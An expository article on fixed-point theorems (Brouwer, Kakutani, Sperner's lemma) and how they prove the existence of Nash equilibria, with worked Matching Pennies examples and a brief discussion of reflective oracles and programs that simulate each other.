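# Fixed-point theorems, the existence of Nash equilibria, and reflective oracles

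## Games, best responses and programs that predict each other

A fixed-point theorem gives conditions under which a map from a set to itself sends at least one point to itself. Mathematicians use such theorems to prove that an object exists without constructing it. In *Fixed Points in Epistemic Game Theory*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler trace the use of these theorems in game theory to John von Neumann's 1928 proof of the minimax theorem, a result about two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The best-known application is John Nash's proof, at the start of the 1950s, that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, a choice of one strategy per player in which each strategy is a best response to the others.

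Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined a device that answers questions about what a program will return, even when the program itself consults the device. Its answers must be correct for programs whose behaviour depends on those answers, so it is not obvious that such a device can exist. The paper uses the same kind of fixed-point theorem to prove that one does, and shows that programs which use it to choose their actions play a Nash equilibrium against each other.

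### Finite games

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a set of players, each with a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' pure strategies. In a game with a single simultaneous move, a pure strategy is one of the available actions. The players act independently, without forming coalitions, and each wants the highest payoff for itself.

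Matching Pennies is about the smallest game that shows why any of this is difficult. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins a point from Odd if the pennies match, and Odd wins a point from Even if they differ. Even's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

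A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff, given what the others do. If both pennies start on heads, Odd is losing, and Odd's best response is tails. Even's best response to tails is also tails. Odd then does better with heads, and Even follows by switching to heads, which returns both pennies to heads. This cycle passes through all four outcomes, and at each one a player gains by switching, so no pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

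Mixed strategies change this. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's available actions, such as heads 60% of the time and tails 40%. To find an expected payoff, multiply the payoff of each outcome by the probability of that outcome and add up the results, treating the players' random choices as independent. If Even plays heads with probability a and Odd plays heads with probability b, Even's expected payoff is

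ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) − a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b = (2a − 1)(2b − 1),

and Odd's is the same number with the sign reversed.

The best responses follow from the signs of the two factors. When b is above 1/2, Even should set a = 1. At b = 0.6, for example, heads earns Even 0.2 on average and tails loses 0.2. When b is below 1/2, Even should set a = 0. When b = 1/2, the second factor is zero, so every choice of a earns zero and is a best response. Odd should set b = 0 when a is above 1/2 and b = 1 when a is below it, and any b is a best response when a = 1/2. The pair a = b = 1/2 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one, because if b were above 1/2, Even would choose a = 1 and Odd would respond with b = 0, which is not above 1/2. The other cases fail in the same way.

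Neither player gains by mixing evenly in this equilibrium, since Even would do just as well by always showing heads. But a must be 1/2 in equilibrium because if it were 0.6, Odd would show tails every time, and Even would then want to change strategy. Nash gives the general criterion that an equilibrium strategy puts positive probability on an action only if that action is itself optimal. A player who mixes is therefore always indifferent among the actions in the mix. Whether real players randomise in this way is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a rival reading on which nobody randomises and the probabilities express what the other players believe. The existence proofs work on either reading.

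### Equilibrium as a fixed point

A fixed point of a map is a point that the map sends to itself. On the numbers from 0 to 1, squaring has two fixed points, 0 and 1.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. An equilibrium is therefore a fixed point of the map that replaces every player's strategy at once with a best response to the others. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, used the idea of "countering" to define equilibrium. One combination of strategies counters another if each strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a combination that counters itself.

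In Matching Pennies, a combination is a pair (a, b) of Even's and Odd's strategies. At (0.6, 0.6), Even's best response is 1 and Odd's is 0, so the map sends this pair to (1, 0). Applying the map repeatedly then gives (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and then (1, 0) again, in an endless cycle. At (1/2, 1/2), every strategy of either player is a best response, so the map assigns to this pair the entire square of possible pairs, including (1/2, 1/2) itself. A map that assigns a set of points to each input is called a correspondence, and a fixed point of a correspondence is a point that belongs to its own image.

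Whether a fixed point must exist depends on the map and on the shape of the space. A player's mixed strategies form a line segment if the player has two actions and a triangle if the player has three. In Matching Pennies, the pairs (a, b) fill a square whose corners are the four pure outcomes.

A map is continuous if a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output, so one can draw the graph of a continuous function on a segment without lifting the pen. A discontinuous map on the segment from 0 to 1 might send every number up to 1/2 to 1 and every number above 1/2 to 0. This map has no fixed point, because its value jumps from above the input to below it without ever equaling it.

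In finite dimensions, a space is compact if it is bounded, meaning that it doesn't extend forever, and closed, meaning that it includes its edges. An endless line is not bounded, and moving every point on it one step to the right leaves no point fixed. The segment from 0 to 1 with the endpoint 0 removed is not closed, and halving every number in it leaves no point fixed, because 0 is the only number that halving doesn't change.

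A convex space contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so it has no dents or holes. A solid disc is convex, and a quarter turn leaves its centre fixed, whereas the same turn moves every point of a thin ring.

The square of mixed strategies is compact and convex, but the set of its four corners, the pure outcomes, is not convex. This is a geometric reason to allow mixed strategies. They fill in the space between the pure outcomes, and Matching Pennies has its equilibrium in the middle of that space. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. The theorem does not apply directly to best responses, because Even's best response jumps from 0 to 1 as b passes 1/2. At b = 1/2, however, every value from 0 to 1 is a best response, so the graph has no gap. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to correspondences of this kind.

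### Machines, halting and oracles

The second problem requires a few ideas from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program. It has finitely many internal states and an unlimited tape, and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Alan Turing described a universal machine that can run any other machine from a written description of it, so one program can simulate another.

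No Turing machine can decide, for every machine and input, whether the machine will eventually halt or run forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* proves this by assuming that such a decider exists and using it to build a machine that halts exactly when it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction.

A coin-flipping machine, or probabilistic Turing machine, can toss a coin at some of its steps and let the result affect what it does next. Each possible output then has a probability, such as a 30% chance of returning 1. Such a machine may halt "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, even if it could conceivably run forever. One example is a machine that tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads.

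An oracle is a device that a program can consult for answers. Turing (1938) introduced the idea in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* as an unspecified means of solving a class of problems, saying only that it "cannot be a machine". An oracle extends what machines can compute, but Turing's earlier argument still applies, so no machine with an oracle can settle the corresponding question about all machines with the same oracle.

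### Two programs that simulate each other

Suppose two programs play Matching Pennies, each with access to the other's source code. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result on self-reference, shows that two such programs can be written. If each tries to predict the other's move by running its code, Even's program runs Odd's, which runs Even's again, and so on, so neither ever returns an answer. An oracle for the ordinary halting problem doesn't help, as Fallenstein and colleagues point out, because it covers only ordinary machines, and the opponent is now a machine with an oracle. They quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who held that a machine cannot predict its opponents perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". The problem is whether any device could give both programs correct predictions.

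*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses experiments to examine how large language models play games in which each move is a program that receives the opponent's code as input.

One partial solution is to simulate only some of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) covers programs that, at each level of simulation, stop with some positive probability and act without simulating further. Under fairly mild conditions, these programs halt against each other almost surely, but for one family of them the expected running time is infinite when at least two of the programs stop with probability below 1/2.

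Programs that simulate each other can halt without playing best responses. Suppose that each program in Matching Pennies plays heads with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs the other program once, with Even copying the simulated action and Odd reversing it. The chain of simulations ends after ten runs on average. If a and b are the probabilities that Even and Odd play heads, then a = 0.1 + 0.9b and b = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − a), which gives a ≈ 0.552 and b ≈ 0.503. Since b is above 1/2, Even's best response is to play heads every time, but it does so only 55% of the time. A simulated run gives Even one sample of Odd's action, whereas Even's best response depends on whether Odd's probability of heads is above or below 1/2. A reflective oracle can make this kind of comparison. Given a query (M, p), it reports whether machine M returns 1 with probability above or below p.

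### What an existence theorem gives

Nash's theorem, "Every finite game has an equilibrium point," guarantees at least one equilibrium but does not single one out in games that have several, as many do. In the game HiLo, Ann and Bob each choose high or low. Each gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing high is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing low. In a third equilibrium, each chooses high with probability 1/3 and gets only 2/3 on average. Nash noted in 1950 that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, and that this need not hold in other games. In one of his 1951 examples, a game with three equilibria, the only reason he offers for expecting a particular one is that empirical tests show a tendency towards it.

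Finding an equilibrium is a separate task. Nash worked one out by hand for a simplified poker game with three players and one-card hands. He eliminated most of the possible behaviours, then solved a system of algebraic equations for the rest. In the equilibrium, the first player opens the betting on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308. So even a toy game with simple stakes can have an equilibrium with irrational probabilities. Nash warned that the work grows rapidly with the complexity of the game, and that analysing much more complex games might be feasible only with approximate methods.

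The existence of an equilibrium also doesn't imply that players will reach it. In Matching Pennies, players who keep switching to their best responses go round the corners of the square indefinitely. In a game played once, players would need correct beliefs about each other's choices beforehand, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long-standing worry about where such beliefs could come from when everyone chooses at the same time. Shared history or culture may supply them in some cases, particularly when the players want to coordinate. Without correct beliefs, players can fail to coordinate even in HiLo. If Ann is certain that Bob will choose low, and Bob is certain that Ann will choose high, then Ann chooses low, Bob chooses high, and both get nothing, although each has played a best response to their beliefs.

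## Brouwer's theorem and Nash's proof of 1951

Best responses can change discontinuously, so Nash used Kakutani's theorem instead of Brouwer's in a proof he published in 1950. In his 1951 proof, which he called "a considerable improvement", he replaced the best-response map with a continuous map that has the same fixed points, so that Brouwer's theorem applied directly. The rest of the argument is elementary, and Brouwer's theorem itself has a proof that requires little more than counting.

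### Brouwer's theorem on a segment

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved his theorem around 1910. Let C be a non-empty compact convex set in a finite-dimensional space, and let f be a continuous map from C to itself. Then some point x in C satisfies f(x) = x. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures, illustrates this with a cup of coffee. No matter how someone stirs the coffee, some point of it ends up where it began.

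In one dimension the theorem follows from the intermediate value theorem. Let C be the segment from 0 to 1, and let g(x) = f(x) − x. Since f maps C into itself, f(0) ≥ 0 and f(1) ≤ 1, so g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. Because g is continuous, it equals zero at some x in C, and there f(x) = x. In a picture, the graph of f runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it has to meet the diagonal y = x.

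The cosine function, with angles in radians, falls from 1 at x = 0 to about 0.54 at x = 1. It therefore maps the segment from 0 to 1 into itself and must have a fixed point there, at about 0.739. The proof gives no formula for this point, though in this case you can find it by pressing a calculator's cosine key repeatedly.

The intermediate value theorem relies on the order of points along a line, which points in a plane lack, but another version of the argument does carry over. We cut the segment into short pieces and mark each cutting point, including the two ends, with R if f moves it right and L if f moves it left. If f leaves one of these points where it is, we have found a fixed point. Otherwise, the left end must get R and the right end L, so somewhere two neighbours have different marks. For the cosine and pieces of length 0.1, the change comes between 0.7 and 0.8. As the pieces get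 shorter, such pairs close in on a point x. Because f is continuous and x is a limit of points marked R, f(x) is at least x. Because x is also a limit of points marked L, f(x) is at most x, so f(x) = x.

### Sperner's lemma and the triangle

Each point in a triangle has three nonnegative coordinates (x₁, x₂, x₃) that add up to 1. Corner 1 is (1, 0, 0), and the side opposite it consists of the points with x₁ = 0. The points of the triangle are also the mixed strategies of a player with three actions, where each coordinate is the probability of one action.

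Let f be a continuous map from the triangle to itself, where each point of the triangle has three nonnegative coordinates that add up to 1. Divide the triangle into small triangles that meet edge to edge. If f moves a vertex v of this division, at least one coordinate must fall, because the sum stays the same. Label v with the number of a coordinate that falls. Coordinate 1 is zero on the side opposite corner 1 and cannot fall there, so no vertex on that side gets the label 1. The same holds for the other two sides. Each corner therefore gets its own number, and each side has only the labels of its two ends. Vertices inside the triangle may get any label.

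Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that every labelling of this kind has an odd number of small triangles with all three labels, and hence at least one. Musin (2014), in *Around Sperner lemma*, calls these triangles colourful and describes the proof in terms of rooms and doors. Each small triangle is a room, and each edge labelled 1 at one end and 2 at the other is a door. A colourful room has exactly one door, a room with labels 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2 has two, and every other room has none.

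Adding up the doors of every room counts each interior door twice, once from either side, and each door on the outer boundary once. Boundary doors can lie only on the side between corners 1 and 2. The labels along that side start at 1 and end at 2, so they change an odd number of times, and the number of boundary doors is odd. The total is therefore odd. Rooms with two doors or none contribute an even amount, so the number of colourful rooms, which contribute one each, is odd.

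The same picture gives a way to find a colourful room. A walk enters the triangle through a boundary door and leaves each room through its second door, if it has one. No room has a third door, so the walk never returns to a room. It ends either in a colourful room or back outside, through another boundary door. Each walk that ends outside uses two boundary doors, and the number of boundary doors is odd, so at least one walk ends in a colourful room. Computer scientists later defined a complexity class, PPAD, based on this kind of search.

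As an example, let f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₂, x₃, x₁), which turns an equilateral triangle by a third of a full turn about its centre. Joining the midpoints of the sides divides the triangle into four small ones with six vertices between them:

| Vertex | Image under f | Label |
|---|---|---|
| corner 1: (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| corner 2: (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| corner 3: (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |
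| midpoint of 1 and 2: (½, ½, 0) | (½, 0, ½) | 2 |
| midpoint of 2 and 3: (0, ½, ½) | (½, ½, 0) | 3 |
| midpoint of 1 and 3: (½, 0, ½) | (0, ½, ½) | 1 |

The only boundary door lies between corner 1 and the midpoint labelled 2. It opens into the small triangle at corner 1, whose labels are 1, 2 and 1. That triangle's other door leads into the middle triangle, whose labels are 2, 3 and 1, and the walk stops there. The middle triangle contains (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the only fixed point of f.

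A colourful triangle need not contain a fixed point, so we take a limit. We choose a colourful triangle from each of a sequence of divisions in which the size of the largest small triangle tends to zero. Because the big triangle is compact, some subsequence of the chosen triangles closes in on a single point x in it. Each chosen triangle has a vertex v with the label 1, where v₁ is greater than f₁(v). These vertices also tend to x, and f is continuous, so x₁ is at least f₁(x). (The inequality is no longer strict, because two sequences can have the same limit even if every term of one is larger than the matching term of the other.) In the same way, x₂ is at least f₂(x) and x₃ is at least f₃(x). The coordinates of x and those of f(x) both add up to 1, so no coordinate of x can be strictly larger than the matching coordinate of f(x). Hence f(x) = x.

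If the walk stops at a finite division, it still yields an approximate fixed point. Suppose that f increases the distance between any two points by at most a factor of λ. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, if the small triangles have sides of at most ε/λ, then f changes each coordinate of the centre of a colourful triangle by at most a fixed multiple of ε. The number of colourful triangles is less informative because, as Musin notes, several of them may converge to the same fixed point.

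### From the triangle to other sets

Most games require more than three coordinates. Simplices generalize triangles to higher dimensions. The three-dimensional simplex is the tetrahedron, which is the set of mixed strategies of a player with four actions. The textbook *Functional Analysis* (2021) proves Sperner's lemma for simplices of every dimension by induction. In a tetrahedron, the rooms are small tetrahedra, and the doors are small triangular faces with the labels 1, 2 and 3. Outer doors can lie only on the face opposite corner 4, since each of the other faces lacks one of these labels. By the lemma for triangles, that face has an odd number of doors. The rest of the count works as before, and so does the limit argument, with one more coordinate.

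The combinations of mixed strategies in Matching Pennies form a square, which is not a simplex. However, sliding each point of a square along the ray from the centre can deform the square into a triangle without tearing it or gluing parts together. Any compact convex set can be deformed into a simplex of the same dimension in the same way. If h is such a deformation and f is a continuous map from the original set to itself, then h ∘ f ∘ h⁻¹ is a continuous map from the simplex to itself. By Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point x, so f fixes h⁻¹(x).

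This also shows that convexity is more than the theorem strictly needs. A crescent is not convex, but it deforms into a disc, so every continuous map from a crescent to itself has a fixed point. Some condition on the shape is necessary all the same. For the ring and the other counterexamples that *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* lists, the last column of the table shows where the proof fails:

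| Hypothesis dropped | Set | Map without a fixed point | What fails in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | segment from 0 to 1 | add 1/2 to numbers below 1/2, subtract 1/2 from the rest | pairs with different marks close in on 1/2, but the map sends 1/2 to 0 |
| Closedness | the same segment without 0 | halve every number | numbers near 0 hardly move, but their limit, 0, is missing |
| Boundedness | the whole number line | add 1 | no right-hand end forces a move to the left |
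| Convexity | a flat ring | rotate about the centre | the hole cancels the count of colourful triangles |

The cancellation in the ring follows from a more general count in Musin's paper, which covers regions with holes. The count is the number of times the labels run through the cycle 1, 2, 3 along the boundary of a divided region, with turns in the opposite direction counted as negative. The edge of a hole is followed in the opposite direction to the outer edge. The count equals the number of colourful triangles whose labels run anticlockwise minus the number whose labels run clockwise. For Sperner's labelling of a triangle the count is 1, so there must be a colourful triangle. If a ring inside a large triangle is rotated by a quarter turn and its points are labelled using the triangle's coordinates, the labels run through the cycle once along the outer edge and once in the opposite sense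 along the edge of the hole. The count is then zero, which does not guarantee a colourful triangle.

### Nash's map

To apply Brouwer's theorem to a game, we need a continuous map from the set of strategy combinations to itself, and its fixed points must be exactly the equilibria. In Nash's map, each player moves some probability towards the actions that would do better than the player's current mixture.

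Let σ be a combination of mixed strategies, in which player i plays action k with probability σᵢ(k). Let uᵢ(σ) be player i's expected payoff, and let uᵢ(k, σ) be what i would get by playing k for certain while everyone else keeps to σ. The gain from k is

gᵢ(k) = max(0, uᵢ(k, σ) − uᵢ(σ)),

so an action that does no better than the current mixture has a gain of zero. Add each gain to the probability of its action. The probabilities then add up to 1 + Gᵢ, where Gᵢ is the sum of player i's gains over all actions, so divide by that number to bring the sum back to 1:

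σᵢ′(k) = (σᵢ(k) + gᵢ(k)) / (1 + Gᵢ).

Doing this for all players at once turns σ into a new combination σ′. This map is continuous because expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities, the larger of zero and a number varies continuously with that number, and the denominator is never below 1. Each player's mixed strategies form a simplex, so the set of all combinations is compact and convex. By Brouwer's theorem, the map has a fixed point.

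It remains to show that the fixed points are the equilibria. Every equilibrium is a fixed point because no player can do better by switching to any action, so every gain is zero and the formula returns σ unchanged.

For the converse, suppose that the map leaves σ unchanged, and consider any player i. The payoff uᵢ(σ) is an average of the payoffs uᵢ(k, σ) over the actions that i uses, weighted by their probabilities. The values in an average cannot all lie above it, so i uses at least one action k with uᵢ(k, σ) ≤ uᵢ(σ), and the gain from this action is zero. Its new probability is therefore σᵢ(k)/(1 + Gᵢ). This must equal σᵢ(k), which is positive, so Gᵢ is zero. Player i thus gains nothing by switching to any pure action, or to any mixed strategy, since a mixed strategy earns an average of what pure actions earn. The same holds for every player, so σ is an equilibrium.

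The proof has to pick an action that the player uses, because for an unused action both sides of σᵢ(k) = σᵢ(k)/(1 + Gᵢ) are zero whatever the gains are. It also matters that Nash's formula adds the gains, because addition can give an unused action positive probability. The multiplicative weights rule, a standard model of learning in games, instead multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on the action's payoff. A probability of zero then stays at zero, so all four corners of the square in Matching Pennies are fixed points of that rule, although none of them is an equilibrium.

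Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics of the Nash Map*, call this a "better response map". Each player's new strategy is a weighted average of the old one, with weight 1, and the improving actions, each weighted by its gain. Each improving action earns more than the old strategy against the others' old strategies, so the new strategy also earns more, unless there were no improving actions. The new strategy is usually not a best response, and it may not be an improvement against the others' new strategies.

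Nash's proof depends on inventing a map from the set of strategy profiles to itself. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) avoids that step by using a theorem equivalent to Brouwer's. For any continuous function F that assigns a vector to each point of a compact convex set C, there is a point y in C such that F(y)·(c − y) ≤ 0 for every c in C. If F(y) is drawn as an arrow from y, no line from y to another point of C makes an acute angle with the arrow. The arrows may point out of C, so nothing needs renormalising. For a game, let C be the set of strategy profiles, and let F(y) list the expected payoff of each player's pure actions against the others' strategies in y. Then F(y)·(c − y) is the sum over players of what each would gain by switching alone from their strategy in y to their strategy in c. Choosing a c that differs from y in only one player's strategy shows that this player cannot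 gain by switching, so y is an equilibrium. This argument is shorter than Nash's, but the proof of the theorem it uses still has to construct a map that stays inside C.

### Symmetric games and the graph of the map

Nash's map treats all players and all actions alike, so if two interchangeable players start with the same strategy, it gives them the same new strategy. The strategy combinations that respect every symmetry of a game form a compact convex set, and the map sends this set into itself, so Brouwer's theorem applies there. Nash concluded that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all its symmetries. For example, suppose two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The two equilibria in pure strategies are not symmetric, because one player chooses A and the other chooses B. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses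 A or B with equal probability.

For two interchangeable players with two actions each, the map on symmetric combinations can be graphed over the segment from 0 to 1, as *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) does for a coordination game. The same can be done for HiLo, in which both players get 2 if they both choose high, 1 if they both choose low, and 0 otherwise. If each chooses high with probability x, high earns 2x and low earns 1 − x, so high is better when x is above 1/3. Switching from this mix to high then gains (1 − x)(3x − 1), and the map sends x = 0.5 to (0.5 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.6, and 0.6 to about 0.70. Below 1/3 low is better, and the map sends x = 0.2 to about 0.185. The fixed points are 0, 1/3 and 1, which are the three equilibria of the game. Applying the map repeatedly moves x towards 0 if it starts below 1/3 and towards 1 if it starts above.

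The graph lies below the diagonal just to the left of 1/3 and above it just to the right. A fixed point of this kind cannot be the only one, because the graph of any continuous map from the segment to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal again on each side of 1/3. *On Sustainable Equilibria* makes the same observation about the middle equilibrium of its own example. The mixed equilibrium of HiLo repels nearby points, which can move toward one of two other equilibria, whereas Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium.

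### Nash's map in Matching Pennies

As before, Even wants the pennies to match, and a and b are the probabilities that Even and Odd play heads. Start at a = b = 0.75. Even's current payoff is (2 × 0.75 − 1)² = 0.25. Heads would earn Even 0.5 and tails −0.5, so the gain from heads is 0.25 and the gain from tails is zero. Even's new probability of heads is

(0.75 + 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

Odd currently earns −0.25 and would earn −0.5 with heads and 0.5 with tails. The gain from tails is therefore 0.75, and heads has none. Odd's new probability of heads is

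0.75/(1 + 0.75) = 3/7, or about 0.43.

So (0.75, 0.75) goes to (0.8, 3/7). Further applications give about (0.65, 0.28), then (0.42, 0.24), then (0.29, 0.40). The point moves clockwise around the equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2).

To see what happens close to the equilibrium, write a = 1/2 + s and b = 1/2 + t, where s and t are small. If t is positive, Even's gain from heads is 2t − 4st, and the gain from tails is zero. Even's new probability is

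(1/2 + s + 2t − 4st)/(1 + 2t − 4st),

which is about 1/2 + s + t if one ignores products of small numbers. When t is negative the gain comes from tails instead, but the approximation is the same. For Odd the corresponding result is 1/2 + t − s. The deviations (s, t) therefore go to approximately (s + t, t − s). The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(s + t)² + (t − s)² = 2(s² + t²).

Each application thus turns the point by an eighth of a circle and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by about √2, or 1.41, so the equilibrium does not attract nearby points even though it is a fixed point. At the fixed point of the cosine, each application shrinks a small deviation to about two thirds of its size, which is why the calculator converges to it.

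The path doesn't move outward forever. Starting from (0.51, 0.5), eight applications of Nash's map go once around the equilibrium and arrive at exactly (0.6, 0.5), ten times as far away as at the start. The linear approximation predicts sixteen times. From a point (1/2 + s, 1/2) with s positive, two applications make a quarter turn around the equilibrium and change the distance from s to exactly 2s/(1 + 4s). For small s this is nearly a doubling. At s = 1/4 the distance stays the same, and above 1/4 it shrinks. The path from (0.51, 0.5) therefore approaches a cycle through eight points: (3/4, 1/2), (3/4, 1/3), (1/2, 1/4), (1/3, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2), (1/4, 2/3), (1/2, 3/4) and (2/3, 3/4). A path that starts at the edge of the square, at (1, 1/2), approaches the same cycle from outside.

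Becker and colleagues studied Nash's map for all games with two players and two actions each and found that its behaviour must be one of three types, which Kitchens (2008) describes in *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*. The behaviour is trivial in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one action is best whatever the other player does. Matching Pennies belongs to a type with "elliptic" dynamics, a word mathematicians use for maps that rotate points about a centre. The third type is "hyperbolic", which usually means that a map draws points in along one direction and pushes them out along another. It includes Chicken, where each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way.

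The outward spiral also occurs with another continuous map, which *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* uses to prove Nash's theorem. Each player chooses the strategy that maximises expected payoff minus the squared distance from the player's current strategy. In an equilibrium every player stays put, because moving incurs a penalty and cannot raise the payoff. Outside equilibrium some player has a better strategy. Moving a small fraction ε of the way towards it raises that player's payoff in proportion to ε, while the penalty is proportional to ε², so the player moves. The fixed points are again exactly the equilibria. In Matching Pennies this map sends the deviations (s, t) to exactly (s + t, t − s), as long as the result lies inside the square. For example, it sends (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.5) in one step.

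Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, consider all continuous rules that determine the players' next strategies from their current ones alone, without randomness. They prove that in some games every such rule has starting points that do not lead to an equilibrium. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. Roughly speaking, the set of all strategy combinations has no hole and the loop has one, so no continuous process can make the whole set settle onto the loop. There are also games, with payoffs between 0 and 1, where no such rule converges even to approximate equilibria, meaning combinations in which each player could gain at most some fixed amount, of up to about 0.09, by switching. These games are not isolated exceptions, since they have positive measure in the space of all games. Some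 rules that use randomness do almost surely reach approximate equilibria.

Convergence is possible in Matching Pennies. If both players move halfway towards (1/2, 1/2) at every step, they converge to it from anywhere in the square, but one must already know the equilibrium to write this rule down. Milionis and colleagues construct convergent rules for all games outside a degenerate class of measure zero, and they themselves call these rules "somewhat trivial". Their construction algorithm takes exponential time unless there is a fast general method for computing equilibria.

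## Kakutani's theorem and set-valued best responses

In Matching Pennies, a player's best response jumps as the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2. If Odd plays heads with probability b, we can take Even's best response to b and then Odd's best response to that. This gives a map from Odd's strategies to themselves that sends every b below 1/2 to 1 and every b above 1/2 to 0. No single value at 1/2 would make this map continuous, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply.

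At b = 1/2, however, Even is indifferent and may choose a = 1/2, which makes Odd indifferent too. The map therefore sends 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. On the graph, this is a vertical line that joins the piece at height 1 to the piece at height 0 and crosses the diagonal at the equilibrium, b = 1/2.

### The theorem and its hypotheses

Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, proved a similar result for any finite number of dimensions. Let C be a non-empty compact convex set in a finite-dimensional space, and let F be a correspondence that assigns to each point x of C a non-empty convex subset F(x) of C. If F has a closed graph, then some x in C belongs to F(x).

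A correspondence F has a closed graph if y belongs to F(x) whenever xₙ tends to x, yₙ tends to y, and each yₙ belongs to F(xₙ). A function is a correspondence whose values are single points, which are convex. A function from a compact set to itself has a closed graph exactly when it is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem is a special case of Kakutani's.

Nachbar (2022), in *Fixed Point Theorems*, uses the map that drops from 1 to 0 to show what each hypothesis does. Only the value at 1/2 changes:

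| Value at 1/2 | Convex values | Closed graph | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 alone, or 1 alone | yes | no | none |
| 0 and 1, nothing in between | no | yes | none |
| every number from 0 to 1 | yes | yes | 1/2 |

The map has the value 1 just to the left of 1/2 and the value 0 just to the right, so a closed graph requires its value at 1/2 to include both 0 and 1. Convexity then requires everything in between. The smallest set that satisfies the theorem's conditions at 1/2 is therefore the whole interval [0, 1].

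One can fill the jumps of any map f from C to itself in this way. For each x, let F(x) be the smallest convex set that contains f(x) and all limits of values f(xₙ) along sequences xₙ that tend to x. This F satisfies Kakutani's hypotheses, so it has a fixed point x. This x is a weighted average of f(x) and those limits, which is a weaker property than being a fixed point of f. Whether such an average is useful depends on what the values represent. An average of best responses is again a best response, but if f can only return "yes" or "no", a point halfway between them is not a value of f.

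Convexity is slightly stronger than the theorem needs. Nachbar describes a 1946 generalisation by Eilenberg and Montgomery that replaces it with a topological condition, which values shaped like a crescent or a plus sign also satisfy. However, it isn't enough for each value to be connected. Let C be a disc of radius 1, and let F(x) be the set of points of the disc at distance exactly 1/2 from x. Each value is a circle or an arc and the graph is closed, but x never belongs to F(x).

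### Kakutani's proof

Kakutani derives the theorem from Brouwer's by replacing the correspondence with continuous functions that approximate it. Suppose C is a triangle, and divide it into small triangles that meet edge to edge. At each vertex v of these triangles, choose any point of F(v). Inside each small triangle, interpolate linearly, so that a weighted average of the three vertices maps to the same weighted average of the three chosen points. The interpolations on neighbouring triangles agree along their common edge, so together they define a continuous function from C to itself. By Brouwer's theorem, this function has a fixed point x.

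This x lies in some small triangle with vertices v₁, v₂ and v₃, so x = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + λ₃v₃ for some nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the points chosen at these vertices. Since the function leaves x where it is,

x = λ₁y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₃y₃, with each yᵢ in F(vᵢ).

We now repeat this with finer and finer divisions. The fixed points, the weights and the chosen points all lie in compact sets, so they all converge along some subsequence. Let x\* be the limit of the fixed points. The small triangles shrink, so their vertices also tend to x\*, and because the graph is closed, the limit of each yᵢ belongs to F(x\*). The equation above also holds in the limit, so x\* is a weighted average of three points of F(x\*). Since F(x\*) is convex, it contains x\*. This last step is the only one that uses convex values. In higher dimensions the proof is the same with more vertices.

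For the map from Matching Pennies, we can cut the segment into pieces of length 0.1 and choose the value 1 at the cutting point 0.5, where the map allows any value from 0 to 1. The interpolated function equals 1 up to 0.5 and falls in a straight line to 0 at 0.6. Its fixed point is 6/11, or about 0.545. With pieces of length 0.01, the fixed point is 51/101, or about 0.505. As the pieces shrink, the fixed points tend to 1/2, and so do the weights on the values 1 and 0.

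We can use the same numbers to see how the proof fails in the other rows of the table. If F(1/2) contained only 0 and 1, only the last step would fail, because the average of 0 and 1 would lie outside F(1/2). If F(1/2) contained only 1, the proof would fail one step earlier, because the values chosen at 0.6, 0.51 and so on would all still be 0, and their limit, 0, would not belong to F(1/2).

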